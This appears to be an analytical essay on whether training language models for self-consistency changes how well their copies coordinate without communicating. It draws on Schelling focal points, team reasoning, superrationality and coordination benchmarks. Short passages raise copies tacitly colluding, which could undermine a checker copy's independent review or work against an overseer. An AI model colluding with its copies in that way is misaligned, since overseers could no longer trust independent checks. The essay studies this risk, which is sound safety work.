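# Does making model copies more self-consistent strengthen their ability to coordinate without communicating?

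## Copies, consistency and focal points

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployments now run hundreds or thousands of copies of one language model at once. Each copy works on its own task, and some systems have one copy check what another has produced. Whether the copies make the same choices without communicating therefore matters in practice. Unplanned agreement saves effort when two copies need to make the same choice, but it can do damage when a developer is relying on the checker for an independent opinion.

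Developers have begun training models to give the same answer regardless of the user's phrasing or opinions. This training might also make a model better at coordinating with its copies, but how plausible that is depends a good deal on what "copy", "self-consistent" and "coordinate" mean. The literature uses each term in more than one sense.

### What copies share and what they do not

The fixed part of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to text. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model, specified by its architecture and weights, from two kinds of instance. A physical instance is a chip running the model at a given time, and a virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Hardware is a poor way to count copies, because one chip can process many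 conversations in parallel, and successive turns of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California. The virtual instance is the unit that matters for coordination, so "copy" here means one running conversation or task, whatever machines it runs on.

Two copies of a model have the same weights and training, but they don't share a context. A copy's context consists of its instructions, including the role they assign it, the conversation so far and any documents it was given. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the context window, the text a model can refer back to while it writes, to a "working memory", and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. Nothing in one conversation reaches another unless someone builds a channel for it, so a copy that has spent an hour on a company's contracts may share little besides its weights with a copy that has just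 started.

Copies also differ by chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model asked to name a flower assigns "rose" a probability of 0.6, "tulip" 0.3 and "daisy" 0.1 at temperature 1. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2, so a lower temperature makes the likeliest token even more likely. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, which in theory makes every run identical. In practice, the services that sell access to models still return different answers, according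 to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

According to Anthropic, a model learns patterns from vast amounts of text during pre-training, and fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, respond helpfully and avoid harmful content. Fine-tuning changes the weights that every copy shares, whereas an instruction in a prompt affects only the copy whose context contains it. Training a model to be more consistent is a form of fine-tuning, so it could affect how copies behave towards one another even if developers didn't intend it to.

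### Three meanings of self-consistency

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of consistency in language models. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found researchers inventing definitions to suit their own projects, using very broad ones or leaving the term undefined. Some of the definitions contradict each other. For coordination, it is enough to distinguish three of them.

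*Sampling consistency* is how often a model gives the same answer when someone runs the same prompt again. A user asks for a name for a brown dog, opens a new conversation, asks again in the same words and gets "Max" both times. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it is, since it forces out tokens that the model would normally avoid. Nor does stability imply truth. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of model errors, has *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025)

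 for its title because some wrong answers never vary. The study counts an error as self-consistent when fifteen random draws and the model's single likeliest answer all agree in meaning and are all wrong.

*Cross-context consistency* is how far a model's answers stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. The dog's owner mentions that it is raining, or that she is a dentist, and the suggestion is still "Max". Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, turned this idea into a measurement. They put an extra sentence in front of a question and compare the answers with and without it. One of their arithmetic problems asks how many more people visited Buckingham Palace on a day with 317 visitors than on the previous day, which had 295. The altered version opens with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle, and the answer should remain 22. The added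 sentence has to stay on the broad topic, give no help or hindrance with the answer, and be more than a restatement of the question. The score is

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′),

where P is the spread of answers to the original prompt, P′ is the spread across the altered prompts, and D is a measure of the distance between them that runs from 0 to 1.

The C3 score compares whole distributions of answers across wordings, so a model can do well on it and badly on sampling consistency, or the other way around. A model that answered "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time under every wording would have a perfect C3 score, though its repeated runs would often disagree. A model could also answer "Max" every time to the plain request and "Bella" every time the user mentioned rain, which would make it consistent across runs of each prompt but give it a low C3 score.

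*Logical consistency* means that a model's answers do not contradict each other. An assistant that says a pharmacy opens at nine o'clock should also answer "no" when asked whether it is open at half past eight. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should train for self-consistency, distinguishes this from cross-context consistency, where a change g to the input x should leave the output the same, so f(g(x)) = f(x). Its example of a violation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to drift towards the user's stated opinion. Logical consistency instead requires the output to change in step with the input. If a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should now reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period.

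The question about coordination is mainly about cross-context consistency, because copies at work rarely have the same prompt. Logical consistency is less relevant, because two copies trying to name the same city can give different answers without contradicting each other.

Whoever writes the test has to decide which differences in context "should not matter". This is easy for the palace problem but harder when one copy writes code and another reviews it. Their roles should change much of what they do, but a developer may still want both to give the same answer about what a line of code does. A model could pass every test that adds a stray sentence about castles and still give different answers in contexts as different as these.

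### Coordination without communication

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on where to meet. Each will go wherever they expect the other to go, so each has to predict what the other is predicting, and so on without end. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Tacit coordination means reaching matching or complementary choices in this way, with no message and no agreement.

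Schelling tried such puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. Asked to name "heads" or "tails" and win if a partner named the same, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Another puzzle told people to meet a stranger in New York City without conferring about the place or the hour. An absolute majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which Schelling thought might explain the choice of station. When people could write any positive number and had to match everyone else, two-fifths wrote 1.

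These answers are focal points, or Schelling points, which people converge on because they stand out, even though the payoffs don't favour them. Schelling attributed this to their prominence and uniqueness. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Prominence depends on who the players are. People lost in a circular area might head for its centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

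The players don't need identical interests either. In another version of heads or tails, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Even so, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. Those B's settled for the smaller prize because choosing tails would probably have left them with nothing.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of choices, 100 win. Each winning pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice, and standard game theory offers no reason to prefer one to another. Yet people tend to settle on salient numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

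That is a pure coordination game, in which all players win if they choose the same option and win nothing otherwise. In an anti-coordination game, players do best by choosing different options. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, study both kinds and calculate how often random choices succeed in each. With two players and n options, the chance of success is 1/n when the players have to match and (n − 1)/n when they have to differ. With five options, those chances are 20% and 80%.

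Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms do better when their AI systems differ. The firms use AI to screen the same job applicants, and each system can concentrate on either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If both systems read the same source, 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, the figure is 73%, because the two firms no longer make the same mistakes. A focal point doesn't help here, because if CVs stand out to both systems, both will read CVs.

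Tacit collusion is coordination without agreement that benefits the players at the expense of a third party, such as customers or an overseer. For example, two petrol stations on the same road may each keep prices high because the other does, without their owners discussing it, and drivers pay more. The players' choices may look just like those in a harmless coordination game, but they are collusion because someone outside the game loses.

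### What the question asks

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, one from before consistency training and one from after it. The developer gives two copies of the earlier version the same choice, in contexts that differ in role, wording and documents, without letting them communicate. The chance that they pick the same option is their match probability. Repeating the test with two copies of the later version shows whether the match probability is higher after training. An increase would mean better coordination in a game that rewards matching, but worse coordination in one that rewards differing. Even for matching games, "stronger ability to coordinate" could mean any of three things.

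One reason copies might match more often is habit. Training has made their answers more alike, so they could match even if nothing in their instructions mentions matching. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tests coordination between isolated copies, compares this kind of convergence to a focal point and attributes it to tendencies that the copies acquired in training. The comparison is loose, because Schelling's couple think about each other and two copies with the same habit need not.

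Another is skill, meaning that the copies become better at matching when they try. "Try" here means only that their answers change when the instructions reward a match. A person asked for any number may write down a birthday, but may write 1 when asked to match a stranger. Ballestero and colleagues separate skill from habit by varying only the instructions. One prompt asks a model to name any city in the world. Another says that a second model is choosing a city too, and that there is a reward only if the names match. Agreement under the first prompt measures habit, and the change in agreement under the second measures the response to the incentive.

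Last, the copies might become more willing to act together when doing so breaks a rule or harms someone else. Neither habit nor skill determines this willingness. Copies that are excellent at finding the same meeting place could still follow an instruction not to meet, while copies that ignore the instruction might fail to find each other. A test of willingness therefore needs a rule against cooperating or someone harmed by it, such as a customer who pays a higher price, and a game of naming cities has neither.

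## Theory: when consistency raises the chance of a match and when it lowers it

When copies match only out of habit, their chance of matching depends on how often each copy gives each answer. In the flower example, the model answers "rose" with probability 0.6, "tulip" with probability 0.3 and "daisy" with probability 0.1. A second copy has been answering emails for a Dutch bulb grower, and in that context its probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Each copy names a flower without seeing the other's answer.

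### Matching by habit

The chance that both copies say "rose" is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. For "tulip" it is 0.15 and for "daisy" 0.02, so the copies match 35% of the time. If p stands for the first copy's probabilities, q for the second copy's and i for an option, the match probability is

M = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

Multiplying out (pᵢ − qᵢ)² and rearranging gives the same quantity in another form:

M = ½ (Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ² − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²).

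The first term, Σ pᵢ², is the chance that two runs of the first prompt agree. It measures sampling consistency and rises as the choices concentrate on fewer options. Σ qᵢ² is the same chance for the second prompt. The last term measures how much the distribution of answers differs between the two contexts, and it is zero when cross-context consistency is perfect. For the flowers, the terms are 0.46, 0.38 and 0.14, and half of 0.46 + 0.38 − 0.14 is again 0.35.

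Training that makes a model "more consistent" could move these terms in quite different ways:

| Effect of training | First copy | Second copy | Σ pᵢ² | Σ qᵢ² | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Both move to their average | 0.45, 0.4, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.4, 0.15 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Both become uniform | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
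| Both concentrate on "rose" | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0 | 0.815 |
| Each concentrates on a different flower | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 1.445 | 0.0925 |

Giving both copies the average of their two answer distributions removes the difference between contexts entirely but raises the match probability by only 0.035. Removing the difference would add 0.07 if nothing else changed, but averaging also makes the answers less concentrated, which cancels half of that gain. In general, averaging adds a quarter of Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² to the match probability. It therefore never lowers the chance of a match between copies in different contexts, but it raises that chance only slightly unless the contexts made their answers very different.

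The uniform case is worse than no training, despite its perfect C3 score. In the last row, each copy has become much more predictable on its own, but the two hardly ever agree. Lowering the temperature also makes each of these two copies more predictable and a match less likely. At temperature 0.5, their match probability falls from 0.35 to about 0.32, and at temperature 0 it is zero, because one always says "rose" and the other always says "tulip".

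Averaging can also make copies that share a context match less often. Two copies with the first prompt match 46% of the time before averaging and 38.5% after. If a coin toss decides each copy's context, the losses for copies that share a context exactly cancel the gains for copies that don't, and the overall match probability is 38.5% before and after. It also stays the same with any number of contexts, as long as they are assigned randomly and independently and training doesn't change the overall frequency of each answer.

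This can mislead anyone who measures the effect with the coordination index, a common statistic. Aharon and colleagues derive it as the chance that two different players, drawn at random from a sample, chose the same option. If nⱼ of the n players chose option j, the index is Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. Ten copies that gave six roses, three tulips and one daisy would score 36/90, or 0.4. An experimenter who pooled equal numbers of copies from both contexts into one large sample would get an index of about 0.385 both before and after the averaging, and might conclude that training had done nothing. The change shows up only in pairs whose contexts differ.

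### Matching on purpose

Copies that know they are supposed to match can do better than they would by habit, but they can also do worse. Cognitive hierarchy models, from economics, describe deliberate play in levels. A level-0 player follows habit, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 partner, and players at higher levels reply to partners at lower levels. In a matching game, the best reply is the partner's most likely choice, so the player can ignore the rest of the partner's distribution.

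If each untrained copy knows the other's habits, the first expects "rose" from itself but "tulip" from the other, so it says "tulip", while the second expects "rose" and says "rose". If each assumes the other's habits are like its own, the first says "rose" and the second says "tulip". Another step of reasoning swaps the answers again, so their success rate is zero either way, compared with 35% without trying to match. After averaging, "rose" is the most likely answer in both contexts, at 0.45 against 0.40 for "tulip", so both copies say "rose" and match every time.

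Deliberate success jumps from zero to one. If training moves each distribution in a straight line towards the average, the two copies have different favourites until they have closed four-fifths of the gap. Up to that point, the chance of matching by habit rises from 0.35 to about 0.384, while deliberate success stays at zero. Copies can also be inconsistent and still coordinate. If one copy's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the other's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, they would do badly on a test of cross-context consistency, but they share a favourite and would match every time they tried.

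These figures assume that a copy has a settled view of what its partner will say and then answers without sampling noise. *A Theory of Strategic Uncertainty and Cultural Diversity* (Kets and Sandroni, 2020) suggests one possible source of that view, introspection. Each player in its model has a private impulse towards one of two actions and treats it as evidence about everyone else's. If a share r of a group leans towards the action that stands out in its culture, a player expects a proportion r² + (1 − r)² of the group to have the same impulse as their own. This is the match formula for two players with identical distributions, and it gives 82% at r = 0.9. For partners from another group, the figure falls towards 50% as the cultural distance grows. At 50%, a player's own impulse is no guide to the partner's.

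If we replace cultures with contexts, the model plausibly explains how consistency training could help copies that try to match. A copy that predicts its partner by consulting its own inclinations will be right more often if those inclinations don't depend much on context, because its partner is then more likely to share them. The copy doesn't have to become better at reasoning about others for this to happen.

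Kets and Sandroni also find that similarity can lead players to match on a worse option. In one of their examples, players want to match the rest of the population, but a "high" action suits economic conditions better than a "low" one. The payoffs can be set so that a player should choose high whenever they expect at least a fifth of the others to do so. In a homogeneous society with r = 0.9, a player whose impulse is to choose low expects only 18% of the others to lean towards high, so they choose low. In a society split evenly between two groups with almost nothing in common, the same player expects about 34% and chooses high. A population of very similar copies could likewise match more reliably on an option that is worse for all of them.

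With many players, the number who must act together also matters. Kets and Sandroni consider an attack on a regime that succeeds only if enough people join in. A homogeneous society is more likely to succeed when the attack needs more than half the population. A society of two equal groups is more likely to succeed when less than half is enough, because attacking may stand out to one group even if it doesn't stand out to the other.

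### Team reasoning and superrationality

Unlike cognitive hierarchy models, which start from habit, two other theories start from what the players know about each other, and they assume more of this knowledge.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, illustrate the first with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get, say, £10 each if both choose high, £1 each if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. In experiments the overwhelming majority choose high, but standard game theory does not explain why. A rational player chooses high if she expects the other to choose high, and low if she expects low, but assuming that both are rational does not determine which she should expect. Most theories of imperfect rationality do predict high, though Gold and Sugden think it unsatisfactory to explain so simple a choice by imperfect rationality.

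In theories of team reasoning, players can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A team reasoner works out which combination of choices is best for the group, then does her part. According to Gold and Sugden, it must be common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, that every member wants to maximize the same measure of success, and that one combination is uniquely best by that measure. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

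The flower game fails the last requirement because matching on roses is worth as much as matching on tulips or daisies. Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should do when there is no unique best combination. If someone added a small bonus for matching on "tulip", team reasoning would lead both copies to choose "tulip", even if they had opposite habits. Consistency in naming flowers across contexts would then be irrelevant, but the copies would still need to understand the goal and the payoffs in the same way despite their different roles.

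Robert Sugden's *The logic of team reasoning* (2003) describes a related condition. An individual can endorse a principle of acting as a team member that applies only given assurance that the others have endorsed it too. Shared weights could be good grounds for that assurance, but only if a copy knows they are shared. A copy has much less reason for assurance if its instructions describe the other party as a contractor's system and don't mention the underlying model.

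The second theory comes from a 1983 column by the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, reprinted in his book *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to answer "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect, without consulting anyone. Each answer would be played against each of the other nineteen. Two C's earned $3 each and two D's earned $1 each, while a D against a C earned $5 and left the C with nothing. Whatever the others do, each friend earns more by answering D. But if all twenty answer C, they get $57 each, compared with $19 each if they all answer D.

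Hofstadter argued that C was the rational answer. If reasoning alone determines the answer, everyone will reach the same one, just as two students who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Either everyone then chooses C or everyone chooses D, and they do better if everyone chooses C. He called reasoners of this kind superrational. They must be rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on that, and so on. Fourteen of the twenty friends who played defected anyway.

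Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, made the standard objection that his choice could not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other answers as fixed and take the extra money. Hofstadter replied that a choice can be evidence about other people's choices without causing them. For example, a pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 should also revise her guess about what is in the other pupils' envelopes, even though her correction does not change their contents.

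Suppose a copy in the two-player game assigns probability c to its partner making the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then earns 3c dollars on average and defecting earns c + 5(1 − c), so cooperation is better once c is above 5/7, or about 71%. Training that raised the agreement between copies from 60% to 80% could therefore turn defection into cooperation without changing either copy's goals. It would do so only if the copies reason like Hofstadter, since a copy that reasons like Nagel defects at any value of c, and only if they estimate accurately how often they agree.

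Unlike naming a flower, long division also has an answer that doesn't depend on who is doing it or what they read beforehand. Superrationality works where the problem determines the answer. Two copies can use it to conclude that they would do well to pick the same flower, but not to work out which one. Two copies with the same weights are also not necessarily "in the same situation", because their instructions and documents may lead them to see the problem differently.

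In larger groups, a little unreliability can undo the argument. Hofstadter describes a puzzle by his friend Bob Wolf in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. Those who hold back get $1,000 each if nobody presses, and nothing if anyone does. If each of the other nineteen independently holds back with probability 0.99, holding back is worth about $826 on average. At 0.88 it is worth about $88, less than the $100 for pressing. Hofstadter argues that such doubts reinforce themselves, because a player who wavers has reason to think the others are wavering too. Higher sampling consistency would help a group of copies here, provided they consistently held back.

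### When the copies have to differ

When the flower-naming copies must give different answers, they succeed 65% of the time before training, 61.5% after averaging, and 18.5% if both concentrate on "rose".

If there are two actions and each copy independently chooses the first with probability p, the copies differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so no identical pair can differ more than half the time. It falls to 0.18 when p is 0.9. In the earlier recruiting example, two systems that each read CVs nine times out of ten would therefore cover both CVs and reference letters only 18% of the time.

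Thinking harder doesn't remove this limit. A copy that expects its partner to read the CVs will turn to the letters, but a partner that reasons the same way will turn to them too. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible outcome in games that reward choosing differently when they were told they were playing against the same model.

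Hofstadter's superrational players face the same problem in his Platonia dilemma. Twenty people can each send a telegram, and if exactly one person does, that person wins a billion dollars. If reasoning leads them all to the same decision, either twenty telegrams arrive or none does, and nobody wins. The best they can do is for each to send a telegram independently with probability 1/20, so that they all follow the same strategy but can still act differently. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time, and this falls towards 37% as the group grows and the probability is adjusted to match.

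He also describes two concerts on the same evening. You are going to one, and you hope your friend Jane will go to the other and tell you about it, because her taste in music is exactly like yours and you would trust her report. But because you have the same taste, she will choose your concert too and won't be able to tell you about the other.

Copies that need to make different choices can use differences in their contexts to do so. If the instructions call one copy the first reader and the other the second reader, both can follow the rule that the first takes the CVs and the second takes the letters, and they will always differ. A weaker tendency also helps. If one role leads a copy to choose CVs with probability 0.9 and the other leads it to choose them with probability 0.1, the copies differ 82% of the time. Training the model to choose CVs with the same probability in both roles would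 reduce that to at most 50%.

### Options that differ only in name

Training for consistency can also make a match less likely if it removes whatever made one option stand out. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the players can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten.

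Suppose k options are interchangeable, and a player's policy stays the same however someone relabels them. Swapping the labels of any two options must then leave their probabilities unchanged, so the two must be equally likely. Every option therefore has probability 1/k, and two such players match with probability k × (1/k)², or 1/k. For three interchangeable flowers that is 0.333, which is the uniform row of the table and slightly below the untrained copies' 0.35.

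Hu and colleagues then lower the reward for one lever to 0.9 points. Two players who guess among the nine better levers score 0.11 on average, but two who both look for a unique lever score 0.9. Their training method, other-play, finds such solutions by having an agent practise with a partner that follows the same policy under randomly shuffled labels. An agent that practises in the ordinary way, with itself, settles on one of the nine better levers and scores a full point in training, but fails when paired with an agent from a separate training run that settled on a different lever.

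Unlike Hu and colleagues' strangers, copies of one language model come out of the same training run, so they share whatever arbitrary conventions that run produced. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. Robots from a single run would all have learned the same side. Copies can use such a convention unless training removes it, which would happen if a developer rewarded the model for being indifferent to labels.

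Treutlein and colleagues also show that looking for a solution that survives relabelling is not always enough, because several may exist. Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers, see what happened, and then pull again. If they match the first time, both could plan to repeat their choice or both could plan to switch. The two plans score equally well and neither depends on the levers' names, but a player who repeats will fail to match one who switches. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play becomes optimal in their setting once the players also share a rule for breaking ties. They regard this reliance on a shared rule as a flaw in how the problem had been set up, since the aim was to avoid arbitrary agreements. It is less of a problem for copies, because their common weights can contain the rule.

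Aharon and colleagues reach a similar condition in their analysis of focal points. They give each player a salience function, which scores every option by how much it stands out. Even if both players have the same function, two options may tie for the top score. Adding a small random amount to each score breaks the tie and leaves a single focal point with probability 1, but both players must use the same random amounts. If each player drew their own, a tie between "rose" and "tulip" could lead one to choose "rose" and the other "tulip".

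When the players have different salience functions, there may be no common focal point. For example, "rose" may stand out far more to one player and "tulip" far more to the other. Aharon and colleagues describe two situations in which players with different functions still converge. Both involve sorting the options into classes whose members stand out equally. In the first, exactly one class has a single member. On Schelling's map with one house and many crossroads, the crossroads are interchangeable and the house is the only member of its class, so the players meet there. In the second, several classes have a single member, but the players agree on which of these options stands out most. If the map also had one pond, the players would need to agree on whether the house or the pond stands out more.

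Two copies would meet the condition of a shared salience function if the same options stood out to them regardless of context, which is roughly the aim of training for cross-context consistency. The tie-breaking condition is harder to meet at ordinary temperatures. Each copy samples independently, so two copies that both assign probabilities of 0.45 to "rose" and 0.40 to "tulip" will often give different answers. To match reliably, they need to choose the most likely answer or prefer one answer so strongly that sampling rarely changes the result.

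### What depends on the training

Training a model to ignore a cue also removes any useful behaviour that depended on the cue. If only one copy sees the cue, as with a stray remark about the weather in one user's message, ignoring it usually makes matching easier. If both copies see it, their answers may match because of it. Suppose both can see the date, and the model says "rose" on even days and "tulip" on odd ones. Two copies asked on the same day always match. If training makes the model ignore the date but leaves each answer equally common overall, they match half the time. A consistency test that varied the date would count this change as an improvement.

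The effect of training therefore depends on which contexts the developer includes. Any formula for M takes the two distributions as given, so it can't be used to predict how far training on stray sentences carries over to copies with different roles.

Whether training for consistency also concentrates the choices on fewer answers depends on the training objective. A developer could penalise differences between the answer probabilities in two contexts, with a penalty such as Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². This penalty is zero whenever the two distributions are identical, whether the copies say "rose" 90% of the time or choose at random. A developer could instead draw one answer in each context and reward the model when the two agree. The average reward is then M, the chance of a match, which reaches its maximum only when both copies are certain of the same answer.

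Another approach is to sample many answers and train the model towards the most frequent one. Pooling the answers from both contexts makes "rose" the most frequent, and training moves the copies towards the row of the table where they match 81.5% of the time. Counting separately for each prompt makes "rose" the most frequent in one context and "tulip" in the other. Training then moves the copies towards the last row, where each copy repeats its own answer on almost every run but the copies match about 9% of the time.

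## Human experiments and the tests built on them

Researchers can separate habit from skill in people, as in language models, by changing only the instructions. In *The Nature of Salience*, a study of pure coordination games, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked one group to answer questions such as "name any flower" and another group to answer the same questions while trying to match an unseen partner. People agreed far more often when they were trying to, so shared habit can't fully explain their agreement.

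### Pick, guess and coordinate

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham that used three instructions and 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. One Nottingham question asked participants to choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Aharon and colleagues, who reuse the results as a benchmark for language models, put the number of participants at around 50.

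Under "pick", participants chose an option with no further information. Under "guess", they guessed what a randomly paired participant would choose, and under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as their partner. Aharon and colleagues spelled out the incentives in their version for language models, where each option carries a number of points, such as 10. A picker earns the points whatever anyone else does, a guesser earns them for a correct guess, and two coordinators both earn them if their choices match.

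The "pick" task measures habit, as does the city-naming prompt that doesn't mention a second model. The "guess" task helps separate the two main theories of how people match. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, coordinators predict each other's inclinations, so they should mostly choose what guessers choose. Under team reasoning, they look for the option that would serve both players best if both looked for it, which could be one that few people like and few would guess.

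The two instructions can overlap. The "guess" prompt for models omits what the partner has been told, so a guesser may assume that the partner is guessing too, which makes the task a coordination game.

### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is the chance that two randomly drawn people gave the same answer. Multiplying it by the number of options gives the normalised coordination index, which averages 1 when people choose at random and equals the number of options when everyone agrees.

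Suppose ten people answer the question about times of the week. When they are told to pick an option, they split 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 across the five options. Of the 90 ordered pairs of people, 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 give the same answer, so the index is 0.16 and the normalised index is 0.78. This is slightly worse than random choice, as can easily happen in a small sample. When they are told to coordinate, they split 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The index rises to 44/90, or 0.49, and the normalised index to 2.44.

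Aharon and colleagues report these average normalised scores for the human participants:

| City | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

On a question with five options, the Nottingham figures would mean that two people agree 24% of the time when picking and 44% when coordinating, against 20% for random choice. Habit alone added little, so most of the gain over chance came from responding to the instruction to coordinate. Even then, participants failed to match more than half the time.

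The cities differ in the "guess" column. In Nottingham, agreement rises by 0.78 from "pick" to "guess" and by only 0.20 more from "guess" to "coordinate". In Amsterdam, it rises by 0.15 and then by 0.58. The Nottingham pattern is what cognitive hierarchy theory predicts, since people who were trying to match agreed about as much as people who were trying to predict. In Amsterdam, agreement seems to have depended more on both players knowing they had the same goal, which fits team reasoning better. Bardsley and colleagues likewise concluded that one experiment supported each theory and that people's reasoning depends on the context.

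Averages of this kind can't settle the matter alone, because the index ignores which option people agreed on. Guessers could all choose one option and coordinators another, and both groups would score the maximum. The individual answers show that Nottingham participants overwhelmingly chose Saturday night both when guessing and when coordinating. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida by a large margin under both instructions, with normalised scores of 2.77 for "guess" and 2.88 for "coordinate". A team reasoner might well have settled on Ontario, the odd one out as the only Canadian province.

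In Amsterdam, people did choose on a different basis when they were coordinating. Aharon and colleagues sorted the options by what made them stand out, and found that people who picked or guessed leaned towards extremes, such as the largest item, while coordinators moved towards an option that was the only one without some property. The sorting is weaker evidence than the choices themselves, because a language model did it and many options stand out in more than one way.

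Later work helps show when people use each method. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, designed games with three ways to match. Two were equivalent to each other, and the third was always best for a team. The third can be best even when it pays less. In a simplified example where two options pay 10 each and one pays 9, players who choose at random between the 10s match half the time and earn 5 on average, while players who both take the 9 always earn 9. Faillo and colleagues found that people were more likely to reason as a team when the third option split the money more equally than the other two, and less likely when the other two paid both players more.

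The human results don't point to a single general ability to coordinate. More uniform inclinations would help a copy that tries to match its partner by predicting its choice, but a copy that looks for the odd one out depends more on its partner classifying the options the same way, and on neither of them being distracted by the payoffs.

### OpenAI's Schelling Point evaluation

Patel and colleagues (2024) built a test for copies of one model on the same principle. Their Schelling Point evaluation, part of OpenAI's Evals framework, shows copies the same words in different orders and asks each to choose one. The copies answer first with no mention of coordination, then again after being told to choose the same word as the other copies. The main score is the coordination gain, which is the second agreement rate minus the first. If copies agree 40% of the time without the instruction and 60%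 with it, the gain is 20 percentage points.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this evaluation to check whether models trained to predict their own answers also became better at coordinating with themselves. It suits this purpose because if a model's answers merely became more uniform, its copies would agree more often in both conditions, and subtracting one rate from the other would remove much of the increase. The gain can also be negative, as it would be for the two flower-naming copies that swap favourites.

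However, subtraction can mislead in studies of consistency training. Suppose that training raises agreement without the instruction from 40% to 85%, and agreement with it from 60% to 90%. The copies now match more often, but the gain from the instruction has fallen from 20 points to 5. The instruction still removes a third of the remaining mismatches, as it did before training. Studies need to report agreement both with and without the instruction, because the gain alone would suggest that training had damaged coordination, and the 90% alone would suggest a skill the copies may not have acquired.

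### What can mislead these tests

The evaluation shuffles the words because language models often favour the first option. Aharon and colleagues found that models chose the first option almost systematically on the question about Florida and Ontario, often with the explanation that another model would probably do the same. That strategy is sensible if both copies see the list in the same order, but it doesn't help them coordinate if the orders differ.

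A few shuffles don't solve the problem. Aharon and colleagues ran each question 30 times in each of three random orders, making 90 runs. Consider a model that always takes the first of five options. If each order begins with a different option, the answers split 30, 30 and 30, and the normalised index over all 90 runs is

5 × (3 × 30 × 29) / (90 × 89) = 1.63.

Sometimes two or all three orders will begin with the same option, which raises the score. The average over all possible sets of three random orders is about 2.3, which is higher than the human average for "coordinate" in both cities, even though the model always picks the first option listed. The expected score returns to 1 if the experimenter reshuffles the list for every run or counts only pairs of copies whose lists were shuffled independently.

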